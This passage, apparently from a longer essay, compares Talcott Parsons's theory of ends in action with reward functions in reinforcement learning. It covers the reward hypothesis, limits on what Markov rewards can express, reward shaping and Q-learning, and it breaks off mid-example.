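# Ends and rewards: can reinforcement learning represent a future state that an agent aims at?

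## What is an end for Parsons, and what is a reward in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns from the results of its actions. After each step the agent receives a single number, the reward, and over many attempts it becomes more likely to choose actions that bring more reward in the long run. Researchers usually define the agent's goal as collecting as much reward as it can.

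In an older account of goals from social theory, a person who acts has an end, a state of affairs they are trying to bring about, and chooses means with that end in mind. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons (1902–1979) based a general theory of action on this idea and defined its terms with unusual care.

An end in Parsons's sense is a state of the world, whereas a reward is a number that engineers use to bring such a state about. For example, someone who wants a robot out of a maze sets the rewards so that the robot gets the most reward by leaving. Nothing in the robot need correspond to the end, because the reward may be only a quantity whose maximisation tends to bring the end about without describing it. Goal-conditioned agents, which take a description of a goal as an input along with the current state, seem to be better candidates for having something like an end. Judging whether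 any of these systems has an end requires an exact definition of one.

### The unit act

Parsons taught at Harvard from 1927 and published his first major book, *The Structure of Social Action*, in 1937. Parsons opens it by asking what destroyed the reputation of Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who believed that individuals pursuing their own interests without interference would produce the greatest possible satisfaction for everyone. He answers that a whole tradition, which he calls positivistic and utilitarian, died with Spencer's reputation, and he argues that a "voluntaristic theory of action" was taking its place. According to *Overcoming Structure and Agency*, a paper on Parsons and Wittgenstein, the book traces a convergence between the theorists Alfred Marshall, Vilfredo Pareto, Émile Durkheim and Max Weber.

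Parsons defines the smallest unit of his theory, the unit act, in a section called *The Unit Act of Action Systems*. He compares it with a particle in classical mechanics. A particle with mass but no location makes no sense, and neither does an act that lacks one of its elements. He is specifying the minimum that a description must include to describe something as action, not claiming that unit acts exist as separate objects in the world.

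That minimum has four elements. The first is an actor. The second is an end, which Parsons defines as "a future state of affairs toward which the process of action is oriented". The third is the situation in which the actor starts, which is developing toward a state that differs from the end in at least one important respect. Parsons divides the situation into conditions, which the actor cannot alter, and means, which the actor can. The fourth is a normative orientation, the standard by which the actor selects among the available means.

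Parsons illustrates an end with a student who has to write a paper on a given subject, an example quoted in Proctor (1977), *Science and action in the work of Talcott Parsons 1928-50*. The end is the finished paper, perhaps at the moment of handing it in. The student cannot yet picture it in detail and works from a general idea. (Parsons calls this the concrete end, and separates it from an analytical end, which covers only the difference that the actor's intervention makes.) We can fill in the rest of the act. The deadline and the set subject are conditions, and the evenings before the deadline and the books in the library are means. A friend's essay from last year is also a means, since copying it would get a paper handed in with much less trouble. If the student rules out copying, the normative orientation explains why, not the end.

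Summaries of Parsons sometimes get normative orientation wrong. *Overcoming Structure and Agency*, for example, defines it as the means that the actor selects, but Parsons describes it as an "independent, determinate selective factor" in the choice of means. He leaves open what kind of standard it is, so it could be technical efficiency, honesty, or a sense of what a ritual requires.

### What makes something an end

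Parsons says that an act is always a process in time and that an end always refers to the future. An end is either a state that would not come about unless the actor did something, or an existing state that would not otherwise stay as it is. Keeping a fire alight can be an end, because the fire will go out if nobody feeds it. Tomorrow's sunrise cannot be one, even for someone who looks forward to it, because it will happen whatever they do.

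Parsons also confines the scheme to things as they appear to the actor. He uses "subjective" for the actor's point of view and "objective" for that of the scientist who observes the actor, and ends belong on the subjective side. An observer who notices that someone's behaviour keeps leading to a certain result has therefore not yet found that person's end, because the result must also figure in the person's own view. Parsons is not fully consistent about this. Proctor finds that the book uses "subjective" in two senses, sometimes for what an action means to the actor and sometimes for any cause in the actor's "state of mind" that does not come from the external world. Only the first sense makes an end something the actor has in view, so it is harder for a machine to satisfy.

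Parsons also gives actors a choice of ends as well as means, adds a standard for choosing, and concludes that error must be possible, since an actor may miss the end or pick the wrong means to it. This only makes sense if the end stays the same whatever actually happens, because nobody could miss an end that was defined as whatever the action produced.

An end is distinct from both the standard for choosing means and the situation. The temptation to copy the essay shows that the end differs from the standard. The distinction between end and situation mattered more to Parsons, because he thought the tradition he was attacking had no way to maintain it.

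Parsons argues that if people chose their ends on the basis of scientific knowledge, as they choose efficient means, acting would amount to adapting to conditions. Ends lie in the future, and the only scientific knowledge of the future is prediction from the present and the past, so an actor who relied on knowledge alone would take ends from the situation. In a passage that Proctor quotes, Parsons says that this reduces the actor's active role to "the understanding of his situation and forecasting of its future course of development". Utilitarian thinkers could avoid this result by treating each person's ends as independent of the situation and of everyone else's ends. Parsons calls such ends random and argues, starting from Hobbes, that nobody who begins with them can explain why social order exists. He named this the utilitarian dilemma, in which ends are either random or reducible to conditions,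 chiefly heredity and environment. He wanted ends that help explain action independently of conditions without being arbitrary. According to Social Theory Applied (2013), he thought the utilitarian chain of means, ends and conditions lacked values.

### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning starts from a different minimum. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, describe an agent and an environment that exchange signals in discrete steps. At step t the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and picks an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, and finds itself in a new state, Sₜ₊₁. A single function describes how the environment responds:

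p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr{Sₜ = s′, Rₜ = r | Sₜ₋₁ = s, Aₜ₋₁ = a}

The environment's dynamics give the probability of each next state and reward, given the present state and action. Once these are known, earlier states and actions don't change the probabilities. This is the Markov property, which Sutton and Barto treat as a requirement on the state. The state must include everything about the past that matters for the future. A task with states, actions, rewards and dynamics of this kind is a Markov decision process.

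One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its learning agent chooses what to do based only on whether the battery is high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat and the robot has to be rescued, the reward is −3. Searching on a low battery can therefore lead to either reward. The probabilities of each action's outcomes, together with the rewards, define the whole task.

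The model has two states, "high" and "low". The designer's end is cans in the bin, but no state of the model corresponds to it. Cans enter the model only through the reward. A designer could easily add cans to the state in this deliberately small example, but the agent has a well-defined goal in the textbook's sense without them.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. To compare policies one needs a measure of how well things go over time, and the usual measure is the discounted return:

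Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent maximizes only the next reward, and as γ approaches 1 it gives later rewards more weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, of its full value. For tasks that end naturally, such as a game, one can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards without discounting.

The value function is the return that the agent can expect, on average, if it starts in state s and follows π from then on:

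Vπ(s) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

The agent does not have to wait for the whole future to play out in order to estimate this, because the value of a state depends in a fixed way on the values of the states that can follow it:

Vπ(s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γVπ(s′)]

Here the sum runs over all actions, next states and rewards. Sutton and Barto call this the Bellman equation for the value function. They illustrate it with a small grid on which an agent moves at random and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move from square A earns 10 and takes the agent to a square on the bottom edge, where bumps are frequent and the value is −1.3. With γ = 0.9, the value of A is 8.8, which is 10 plus 0.9 times −1.3. Any move from square B earns only 5 but leads to a square with a value higher than −1.3, and the value of B is 5.3.

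So the value function refers to the future, well beyond the next step, but it represents that future as a number. Someone who knew only that A is worth 8.8 could not work out where the agent will end up.

Rewards are also loosely tied to the ends that people use them for. To get a robot out of a maze, designers often give it −1 for every step it spends inside, so that the quickest escape has the highest return. They could instead give +1 for escaping and discount it, and a quick escape would again do best. Both rewards serve the same end, but the first contains no signal that singles out the exit. Sutton and Barto set a third version as an exercise, with +1 for escaping, no other reward and no discount, and ask the designer, "Have you effectively communicated to the agent what you want it to achieve?" This version fails because every successful run has a return of 1, however many steps it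 took, so the agent has no incentive to escape faster.

Rewards can also represent the end of maintaining a state, such as keeping the fire burning. In another textbook task, the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole on top of it from falling over. The agent receives a reward of −1 each time the pole falls, and because it gives later penalties less weight, it does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

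The reward format separates ends from standards less well. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", which sounds close to Parsons's distinction between an end and a normative orientation. But in their example, a robot arm receives a reward of 1 for each object it picks up and places, and a small penalty for jerky movement. Having the object in its place is an end, while smoothness is, for most purposes, a standard for choosing among ways of getting it there. The agent receives only the sum of the reward and the penalty, and nobody could separate the two from that sum alone.

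### The reward hypothesis

This practice rests on a general claim, the reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. In the textbook's words, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...", where the signal is the reward.

"Received" means that the agent is given the number and does not choose it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that this allows two readings. In the first, which they call the case of subjective goals, the reward is part of what the agent observes, or something it can compute from its observations. In the second, an outside observer supplies the number and the goals are objective, meaning that they belong to a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue them. Parsons uses "objective" differently. His objective observer studies the ends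 that an actor has, while the outside observer in the second reading has goals for the actor to pursue.

A scalar reward is a single number, even though states and actions can be long lists of sensor readings or motor commands. Everything that matters therefore has to be measured on one scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this excludes purposes involving goods that nobody can compare or measure against each other.

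"Cumulative" means that rewards add up over time. The sum may be a plain total or a discounted one, and Bowling and colleagues also bring long-run averages under the same formula by letting the discount vary from one transition to the next. The sum covers the whole course of events, whereas Parsons's end is a state that the process leads to. A designer can imitate such an end by giving no reward until the state arrives, as in chess, where the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The hypothesis does not require rewards to be assigned this way.

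The vaguest words in the hypothesis are "goals and purposes", and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, remarks that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by them. Bowling and colleagues take them to be preferences between possible histories, or between gambles over histories, and work out which preferences a reward can match. This makes the claim precise enough to prove things about, but it also moves some distance from what Parsons means by an end. A preference ordering ranks every history against every other, including histories that nobody could bring about, and it does not mark any of them as the one the actor is working towards. For example, a student can prefer a world with no deadlines to any other while working towards finishing a paper by Friday.

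### The boundary of the agent

Sutton and Barto place the source of reward outside the agent, in the environment. Their general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of the environment, so the boundary marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". A robot's motors, linkages and sensors normally count as part of the environment, and so do the muscles, skeleton and sense organs of a person or an animal.

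The computation of reward also counts as outside the agent. It presumably happens within the physical body of the robot or animal, but it defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This holds even if the agent knows exactly how its rewards depend on its actions. Such an agent may still find the task hard, much as people can understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

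Parsons had drawn a similar boundary between the actor and the situation in 1937, also placing it well inside the body. He says the actor is an "ego" or "self", not the organism that a biologist studies. For the actor, the body is as much a part of the situation as the external environment, and even the actor's "mind" supplies some of the conditions of action.

Sutton and Barto differ from Parsons over what remains on the agent's side of the boundary. They use control to separate the agent from everything else. Parsons uses it within the situation, to separate means, which the actor can control, from conditions, which the actor can't, and he treats the end as a further element that is neither. In his terms, the rule that produces the rewards is a condition, because the agent cannot alter it. If the rewards also define the agent's goal, as Sutton and Barto's textbook says, then the goal becomes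 part of the situation, and Parsons objected to placing it there.

A defender of the textbook can reply that people do not control what they want either. Taha, reporting a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example that someone who enjoys pizza cannot simply decide to dislike it. This is true, and Parsons can accept it, since he allows that bodies and minds supply conditions. But in his scheme, liking something does not yet make it an end. A person who likes pizza may or may not set out to have it for dinner, and Parsons explicitly gives the actor a range of choice over ends. The agent in a Markov decision process chooses only actions, and the rewards determine what counts as doing well. If such an agent has anything like an end, the place to look for it seems to be in what the agent has learned, rather than in the reward function. That includes its policy,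 its value function, and, if it has one, its world model (a part that predicts which states will follow from which actions).

### Three separate questions

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) observes that the word "goal" is used in conflicting ways in reinforcement learning, and that defining a goal as maximising return is limiting. Much of the confusion comes from asking several questions at once.

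An end can be expressed as a reward if a designer can write down a reward signal such that an agent that maximises it will bring the end about. For escaping from a maze, a reward of −1 per step is enough. We can determine this without looking inside an agent.

To tell whether an agent represents an end, one has to look inside it for something that describes the future state. The can-collecting robot has a perfectly good reward, but its agent has no way to describe a can. We also cannot tell what an agent is aiming at just from the fact that it learns from a reward. Standard theory uses the same number to teach the agent and as the thing the agent tries to maximise, but De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, separates these two roles. He argues that in people and animals, reward signals are evidence about some further quantity, and the mind represents and pursues that quantity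 rather than the signals. If he is right, we could not determine what an animal was aiming at even from a complete record of its reward signals.

The remaining question is whether the end is the agent's own. An agent could contain an accurate description of a state and use it to guide its actions while the end belonged entirely to somebody else. Much of the literature assumes such an arrangement. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* restates the reward hypothesis as a claim about any goal that a designer might conceive of, and in *Reinforcement Learning* the user defines the reward to encourage the behaviour they want. But where an end came from does not determine whose it is, so the agent may still have one. Parsons's student did not choose the subject of the paper, yet Parsons counts the finished paper as the student's end because the student has it in view while working.

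## Can every end be written as a reward?

The easiest end to write as a reward is reaching a particular state g, such as the square just outside a maze. The designer gives the agent a reward of 1 when it arrives at g and 0 otherwise, and ends the attempt on arrival. An agent that arrives at step T gets a return of γᵀ⁻¹, so when γ is below 1, arriving sooner gives a higher return.

This is a little less exact when outcomes depend on chance, because the agent maximises the average of γᵀ⁻¹, which combines the probability of getting out with the speed. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent can take either a safe route of eleven steps or a short cut of two steps that leaves it stuck forever half the time. The safe route is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the short cut is worth half of 0.9, or 0.45, so the agent takes the short cut. A designer who mainly wants the agent to get out can raise γ to 0.99.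 The agent then takes the safe route, which is worth about 0.90, compared with about 0.50 for the short cut.

Rewards can also pick out a whole way of behaving. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a designer can make any single policy optimal, provided that the policy always takes the same action in the same state. One way is to give a reward of 1 when the agent takes the action the policy would take, and 0 otherwise. Difficulties arise when several policies would be acceptable, or when it matters how the agent behaves if it fails to find the best one.

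### Three kinds of task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study these difficulties by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. They ask what a task is, and then whether Alice can find a reward that conveys it. The environment is finite and fixed, including its states, discount rate and starting state. Alice may use any Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the current state, action and next state.

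A task can be a set of acceptable policies. Alice sorts all the deterministic policies into those she would accept and those she wouldn't. A reward function expresses her task if every acceptable policy has the same expected return from the start state and every other policy has a lower one.

A task can also be an ordering of policies. Abel and colleagues motivate this with a grid that contains a goal square and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal quickly, walking into the fire and standing still at the start both count as failures, although most designers would much prefer the robot that stands still. An ordering can rank standing still above walking into the fire. A reward function expresses the ordering if the policies' expected returns match every comparison that Alice makes. The returns of policies she doesn't compare can be in any order.

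Finally, Alice can order trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions over a fixed number of steps. For example, she could rank safely reaching the goal in under thirty steps above reaching a halfway point in under twenty. The trajectories' returns must then follow the same order.

Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of task, some environments contain tasks that no Markov reward function can express. In one of their examples, which is of little concern, Alice accepts only a policy that takes a certain action in a state Bob will never reach. No reward can favour that policy over one that differs only in that state, because Bob behaves identically under both. Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences by assuming that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories with the same probabilities. This assumption doesn't exclude anything Alice wants if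 she only cares about what actually happens.

### Going round in one direction

The more serious failures involve tasks that Bob could easily carry out. On DeepMind's website, Abel and colleagues describe a robot that has to go all the way round a small grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Suppose the grid is a ring of eight cells around a central block. In each cell the robot can step in either direction, its steps never fail, and the state is the cell it is in. A deterministic policy picks one direction for each cell, so there are 2⁸ = 256 of them. Two are acceptable, the one that always steps clockwise and the one that always steps counterclockwise.

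Suppose some reward function R makes both of these optimal, and write V*(s) for the highest return that the robot can get from cell s. The clockwise policy passes through every cell, and it must achieve V*(s) from each one. If the robot could do better from some cell onwards, it could also do better from the start, by walking clockwise to that cell and then switching to the better plan. So for every cell s,

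V*(s) = R(s, clockwise) + γV*(next cell clockwise)

The counterclockwise policy also passes through every cell, so the same argument gives

V*(s) = R(s, counterclockwise) + γV*(next cell counterclockwise)

In every cell, then, the two steps are equally good, provided the robot does well afterwards. Now take any of the other 254 policies and follow it from the start, s₀. Whichever way each step goes, it satisfies one of the two equations, so we can substitute each into the one before:

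V*(s₀) = R₁ + γV*(s₁) = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²V*(s₂) = …

After n steps the leftover term is γⁿV*(sₙ), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The rest is the policy's return, which therefore equals V*(s₀), so the policy is optimal. One such policy steps clockwise from the starting cell and counterclockwise from the next, so the robot moves back and forth between two cells forever. Any Markov reward that makes both round trips optimal makes this policy optimal too.

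Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies can earn different amounts as long as each beats every unacceptable one. This doesn't help here. If one of the round trips falls short of the optimum, the policy improvement theorem implies that the robot could reverse direction in some cell without lowering its return from the start. That change produces one of the 254 unacceptable policies, which therefore does at least as well as the round trip.

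To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew batches of 200 random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. The share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment. Alice can't always avoid this requirement by finding a reward that works everywhere, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

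Going round in one direction concerns how the robot moves, so it is closer to a normative orientation and not obviously an end in Parsons's sense. But having completed a lap is a future state of affairs, and the robot's current cell isn't enough to tell whether it has done so. Similarly, a paper on the teacher's desk may look the same whether or not the student copied it. A student who wants to hand in their own paper has an end that depends partly on history.

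### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues treat goals as preferences between gambles over histories. They prove that, when the discount can vary between transitions, a Markov reward can match such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of the axioms come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

Completeness requires the person with the goal to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. A judge who cares about justice and mercy may have no view about how much of one would make up for a loss of the other. This is different from indifference, because a tiny improvement to either of two verdicts would sway someone who was indifferent between them, but it might not sway the judge.

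Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A cleaning robot that follows the majority of three housemates can break this rule even if each housemate obeys it. If they rank the kitchen, hall and bathroom in the orders KHB, HBK and BKH, a majority wants the kitchen cleaned before the hall, the hall before the bathroom, and the bathroom before the kitchen.

Independence is less obvious. If someone prefers A to B, they must still prefer A when each option has the same chance of being replaced by a third outcome, C. Suppose a company wants as many deliveries as possible while using no more than 10 litres of fuel a day on average. Plan A makes 8 deliveries on 10 litres, and plan B makes 12 on 14 litres. Only plan A is within the limit, so the company prefers it. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the van goes out. Plan A averages 4 deliveries on 5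 litres, and plan B averages 6 on 7 litres. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use a small abstract environment to make the same point about constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above a threshold.

Continuity requires a break-even point. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Consider a company that wouldn't accept any risk of injury for the sake of more deliveries. It prefers 12 safe deliveries to 8 safe deliveries, and 8 safe deliveries to an injury. With no risk of injury, the 12 deliveries are better than the 8. With any risk at all they are worse, so there is no break-even point. (Few companies really behave like this, since sending out a van always carries some risk.)

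The new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, governs what happens when a step comes before everything else. If u is the utility of a gamble, and t·A is gamble A with the transition t added at the beginning, the axiom amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1

So an earlier step can weaken the preference between A and B, but it can't reverse it. When γ(t) is 1, the axiom means that someone who will get one of two histories on a coin toss doesn't care which of them has an extra step in front of it.

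The ring violates this axiom. Let A be a clockwise step and B a counterclockwise one. After a first clockwise step, A is better, so u(A) − u(B) must be positive. After a first counterclockwise step, B is better, so the same difference must be negative. No values of γ(t) between 0 and 1 allow both.

When all five axioms hold, the utility of a history that begins with t and continues with h is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which has the same form as the Bellman equation. The theorem now also has a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean 4. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls the reward hypothesis "axiomatically settled" by this result. Bowling and colleagues are more careful, and neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis. They have settled which goals a Markov reward can match, but not how many of the goals people care about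 are among them.

Psychologists have known for decades that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. Their reply works for violations that are mistakes, which a person might want to correct on reflection. It works less well for the company with the fuel limit, which understands the consequences of its rule and wants to keep it.

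### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate examine three families of tasks that designers often care about. They require a reward to rank all policies exactly as the task does. This standard is strict because a robot in a complicated environment will probably never find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

The first family has several objectives, each with its own reward, and a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can replace the separate rewards and the rule only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. A single reward therefore cannot represent maximising whichever objective is doing worst, meeting as many thresholds as possible, or using a second objective only to break ties in the first.

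*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar objection to the reward-is-enough hypothesis, the claim that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence. Its proponents wrote that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues agree, but point out that some good compromises don't score highest under any choice of weights.

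For example, suppose a care robot has two patients. It can spend the day with the first, which gives them scores of 10 and 0, or with the second, which gives them 0 and 10. If it divides its time, it loses so much of the day to travelling that each patient gets a score of 4. Under any weighted average, at least one of the one-sided plans scores 5 or more, while the shared plan scores 4, so no weights favour sharing. Tossing a coin each morning would give both patients an average of 5, but each day one of them would go without care.

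Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that pain and hunger can't be combined into a single reward because they matter on different time scales. This is less convincing, because the state can include how hungry the animal is, and the reward for eating can depend on it. Their point about changing priorities is stronger. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when the weights change, whereas an agent that has only received the total has no record of what went into it. This helps the agent learn but doesn't affect which goals a single number can represent.

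In the second family, the designer cares about risk. Many people would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this with a concave utility function, which gives each extra unit less weight than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that designers can't get this effect by rewriting a Markov reward. For γ of at least 0.5, if two rewards put every conceivable infinite trajectory in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. Whether a gamble is worthwhile may depend on how much the agent has already gained, and the current state may not include that information. The theorem's condition applies even to trajectories that the environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if an environment branches like a tree, so the agent never returns to an earlier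 state, a designer can transform the returns however they like.

The third family, called modal tasks, concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might be told to always remain able to return to where it started, which it can do without ever going back. Remaining able to return is also a clear case of an end in Parsons's sense, because it is a state of affairs that might not last if the robot did nothing to preserve it.

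In any one environment, a designer can write an ordinary reward for a modal task by listing the states from which the agent can return and penalising the rest. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no single reward does this in every environment. They conclude that ordinary rewards largely fail to capture modal tasks, because reinforcement learning is meant for giving agents tasks in environments that nobody fully knows. A designer who does know the environment could fairly say that the reward works.

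### What a richer state can repair

Defenders of reward can answer many of these examples well by adding information to the state. On the ring, adding the direction of the robot's last step is enough. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for every step in the same direction as the one before and 0 for a reversal. Both round trips are optimal, and any policy that reverses gets less reward.

The reply also handles some cases of risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this if the state includes the first reward, but not otherwise. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that adds such information to the state automatically.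 The designer writes rewards for past events in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and the algorithm constructs an equivalent Markov decision process with a larger set of states.

There is even a general recipe. If preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Bowling and colleagues let the reward for a transition t after history h be

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

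Here h·t is the history with t added at the end. The rewards along any history then add up to its utility, so the agent maximises exactly what the designer prefers. But the reward can depend on the whole history, which the agent must then remember. Two actions alone allow more than a million possible sequences of twenty steps, and Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that a limited agent or observer may be unable to compute the reward at all. Abel and colleagues consider only Markov rewards, partly because learning gets much harder as histories lengthen.

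So the dispute about Markov rewards is largely about whether the designer can change the states. Abel and colleagues treat them as given, while their opponents treat them as part of the design. The opponents seem right that adding one piece of information to the state is a small change for a task like the ring. But adding information doesn't remove the other four axioms, because the agent still maximises the average of a single number. No matter what the state includes, a sum of rewards can't reproduce the company's preferences about average fuel use.

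One way past this limit is to give the reward more than one dimension. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, considers an environment with two states and two actions, in which the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. As on the ring, no single Markov reward makes only these policies optimal. Miura uses a two-dimensional reward, which is (1, −1) whenever the agent takes the second action and (0, 0) whenever it takes the first. A policy counts as acceptable if its discounted total is at least 2 in the first dimension and at least −8 in the second. With γ = 0.9, a policy that never takes the second action falls short in the first dimension, a policy that always takes it falls short in the second, and the two acceptable policies meet both minimums. Miura proves that for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, there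 is a reward of this kind that picks out exactly that set, as long as no unacceptable policy takes the same actions in the same states equally often, after discounting, as an acceptable one. The reward may need as many dimensions as there are unacceptable policies.

A single end in Parsons's sense is easier to write as a reward than most of these examples, because it need not include a ranking of every possible history. Rewarding the agent when it reaches the desired state is often enough. When it isn't, the state description usually omits something relevant, such as whether the student copied the paper. Rewards have more fundamental limits when a designer also wants them to determine how much risk to take for the end, or how to balance it against other ends.

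### What the numbers mean

If a reward expresses a task perfectly, so do many others. The robot from the textbook gets 1 for each can and −3 each time it has to be rescued. If it got 7 and −21 instead, every return would be seven times as large, but the ranking of policies would stay the same. A reward of 7 is therefore not enough, on its own, to tell whether the robot has done something important.

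Adding a constant to every reward is riskier because it can change which policy is best if the task can end. In a task that never ends, it raises the return of every policy equally. But in a maze where the robot gets −1 for each step until it leaves, adding 2 to every reward would give it 1 for each step, so it would get a higher return by staying inside.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identify a much larger class of harmless changes. Designers often add rewards for progress, a practice known as shaping, because an agent that gets nothing until it reaches the exit may take a very long time to learn. The safe way to do this is to choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and to add

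F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole run that starts in s₀, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. If the task goes on forever and γ is below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies from s₀ doesn't change.

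In the maze, Φ could be minus the distance to the exit. With γ = 1, the robot then gets an extra 1 for every step closer and loses 1 for every step away. A robot that starts ten steps from the exit gains a total of 10 from shaping by the time it escapes, however much it wanders. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of addition can lead to worse policies, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

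Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and sets a smaller goal of beating the previous day's time. If the runner is rewarded for improving but not penalized for getting slower, the best plan is to slow down and speed up again over and over. The reward must also include a penalty for getting slower, just as the robot loses 1 for stepping away from the exit.

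Abel and Ho compare such changes to paraphrase. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" describes the same event as a passive sentence with the cat as its subject, although the grammar is different. In their account, rewards belong to the syntax of a goal, and so do the rules for adding them up into values. The meaning of a reward function is the preference over policies that results, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same way. Potential-based shaping therefore changes the form of a goal and leaves its meaning alone. The theorems about Markov rewards become results about what one language can express. (Abel and Ho's informal version of the 2021 theorem says that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. The original proves this only for some environments.)

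This explains why a reward number has no meaning by itself. It also allows for choosing a goal language for reasons other than expressive power. Markov rewards are popular largely because they make values easy to compute. Abel and Ho list alternatives, such as logical formulas and programs that produce rewards, which can express more but may be harder to work with.

Abel and Ho's idea of meaning still differs from Parsons's idea of an end. They note that the goals of eating out less and cooking at home more are similar in meaning, since they lead to much the same behaviour. They add that cooking may be easier to plan for, because a person can start by thinking of a dish. Parsons defines an end from the actor's point of view, so for him these could be two different ends, since one person aims to have a home-cooked dinner and the other aims to avoid a restaurant. So part of what makes something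 an end for Parsons falls under syntax for Abel and Ho.

The same gap exists between Alice and Bob. Alice may want the robot to circle the block because she is guarding a building. Once the last direction is added to the state, her reward expresses the task exactly, but Bob receives only cells, directions, ones and zeros. Abel and colleagues explicitly allow Alice to know far more about the task than Bob can represent, and leave to future work whether rewards can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour. Alice can use their theorems to check whether she has specified her end correctly, but the theorems would still hold if Bob had no representation of a patrol, or of anything beyond which step to take next.

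## Does an agent trained on reward represent what it is heading for?

How much an agent represents depends on how it learns. In Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods, the agent needs to represent very little. It keeps a table with one number for each state and action pair. The number Q(s, a) estimates the return the agent will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. All the numbers can start at 0.

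Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes a single number in the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The agent looks up the highest number for any action a′ in the new state, multiplies it by the discount γ, and adds the reward it has just received. This gives a new estimate of what action a was worth. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the agent then moves the old estimate towards the new one.

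After the update, the agent can discard the step. The table has no column for s′, so it doesn't record where any action leads. The next time the agent is in s, it usually takes the action with the highest number, but it occasionally picks one at random, which lets it discover better actions.

### A corridor with five cells

Imagine five cells in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 2 and can step left or right, except at the ends, where it can only step back. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. All other rewards are 0. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5.

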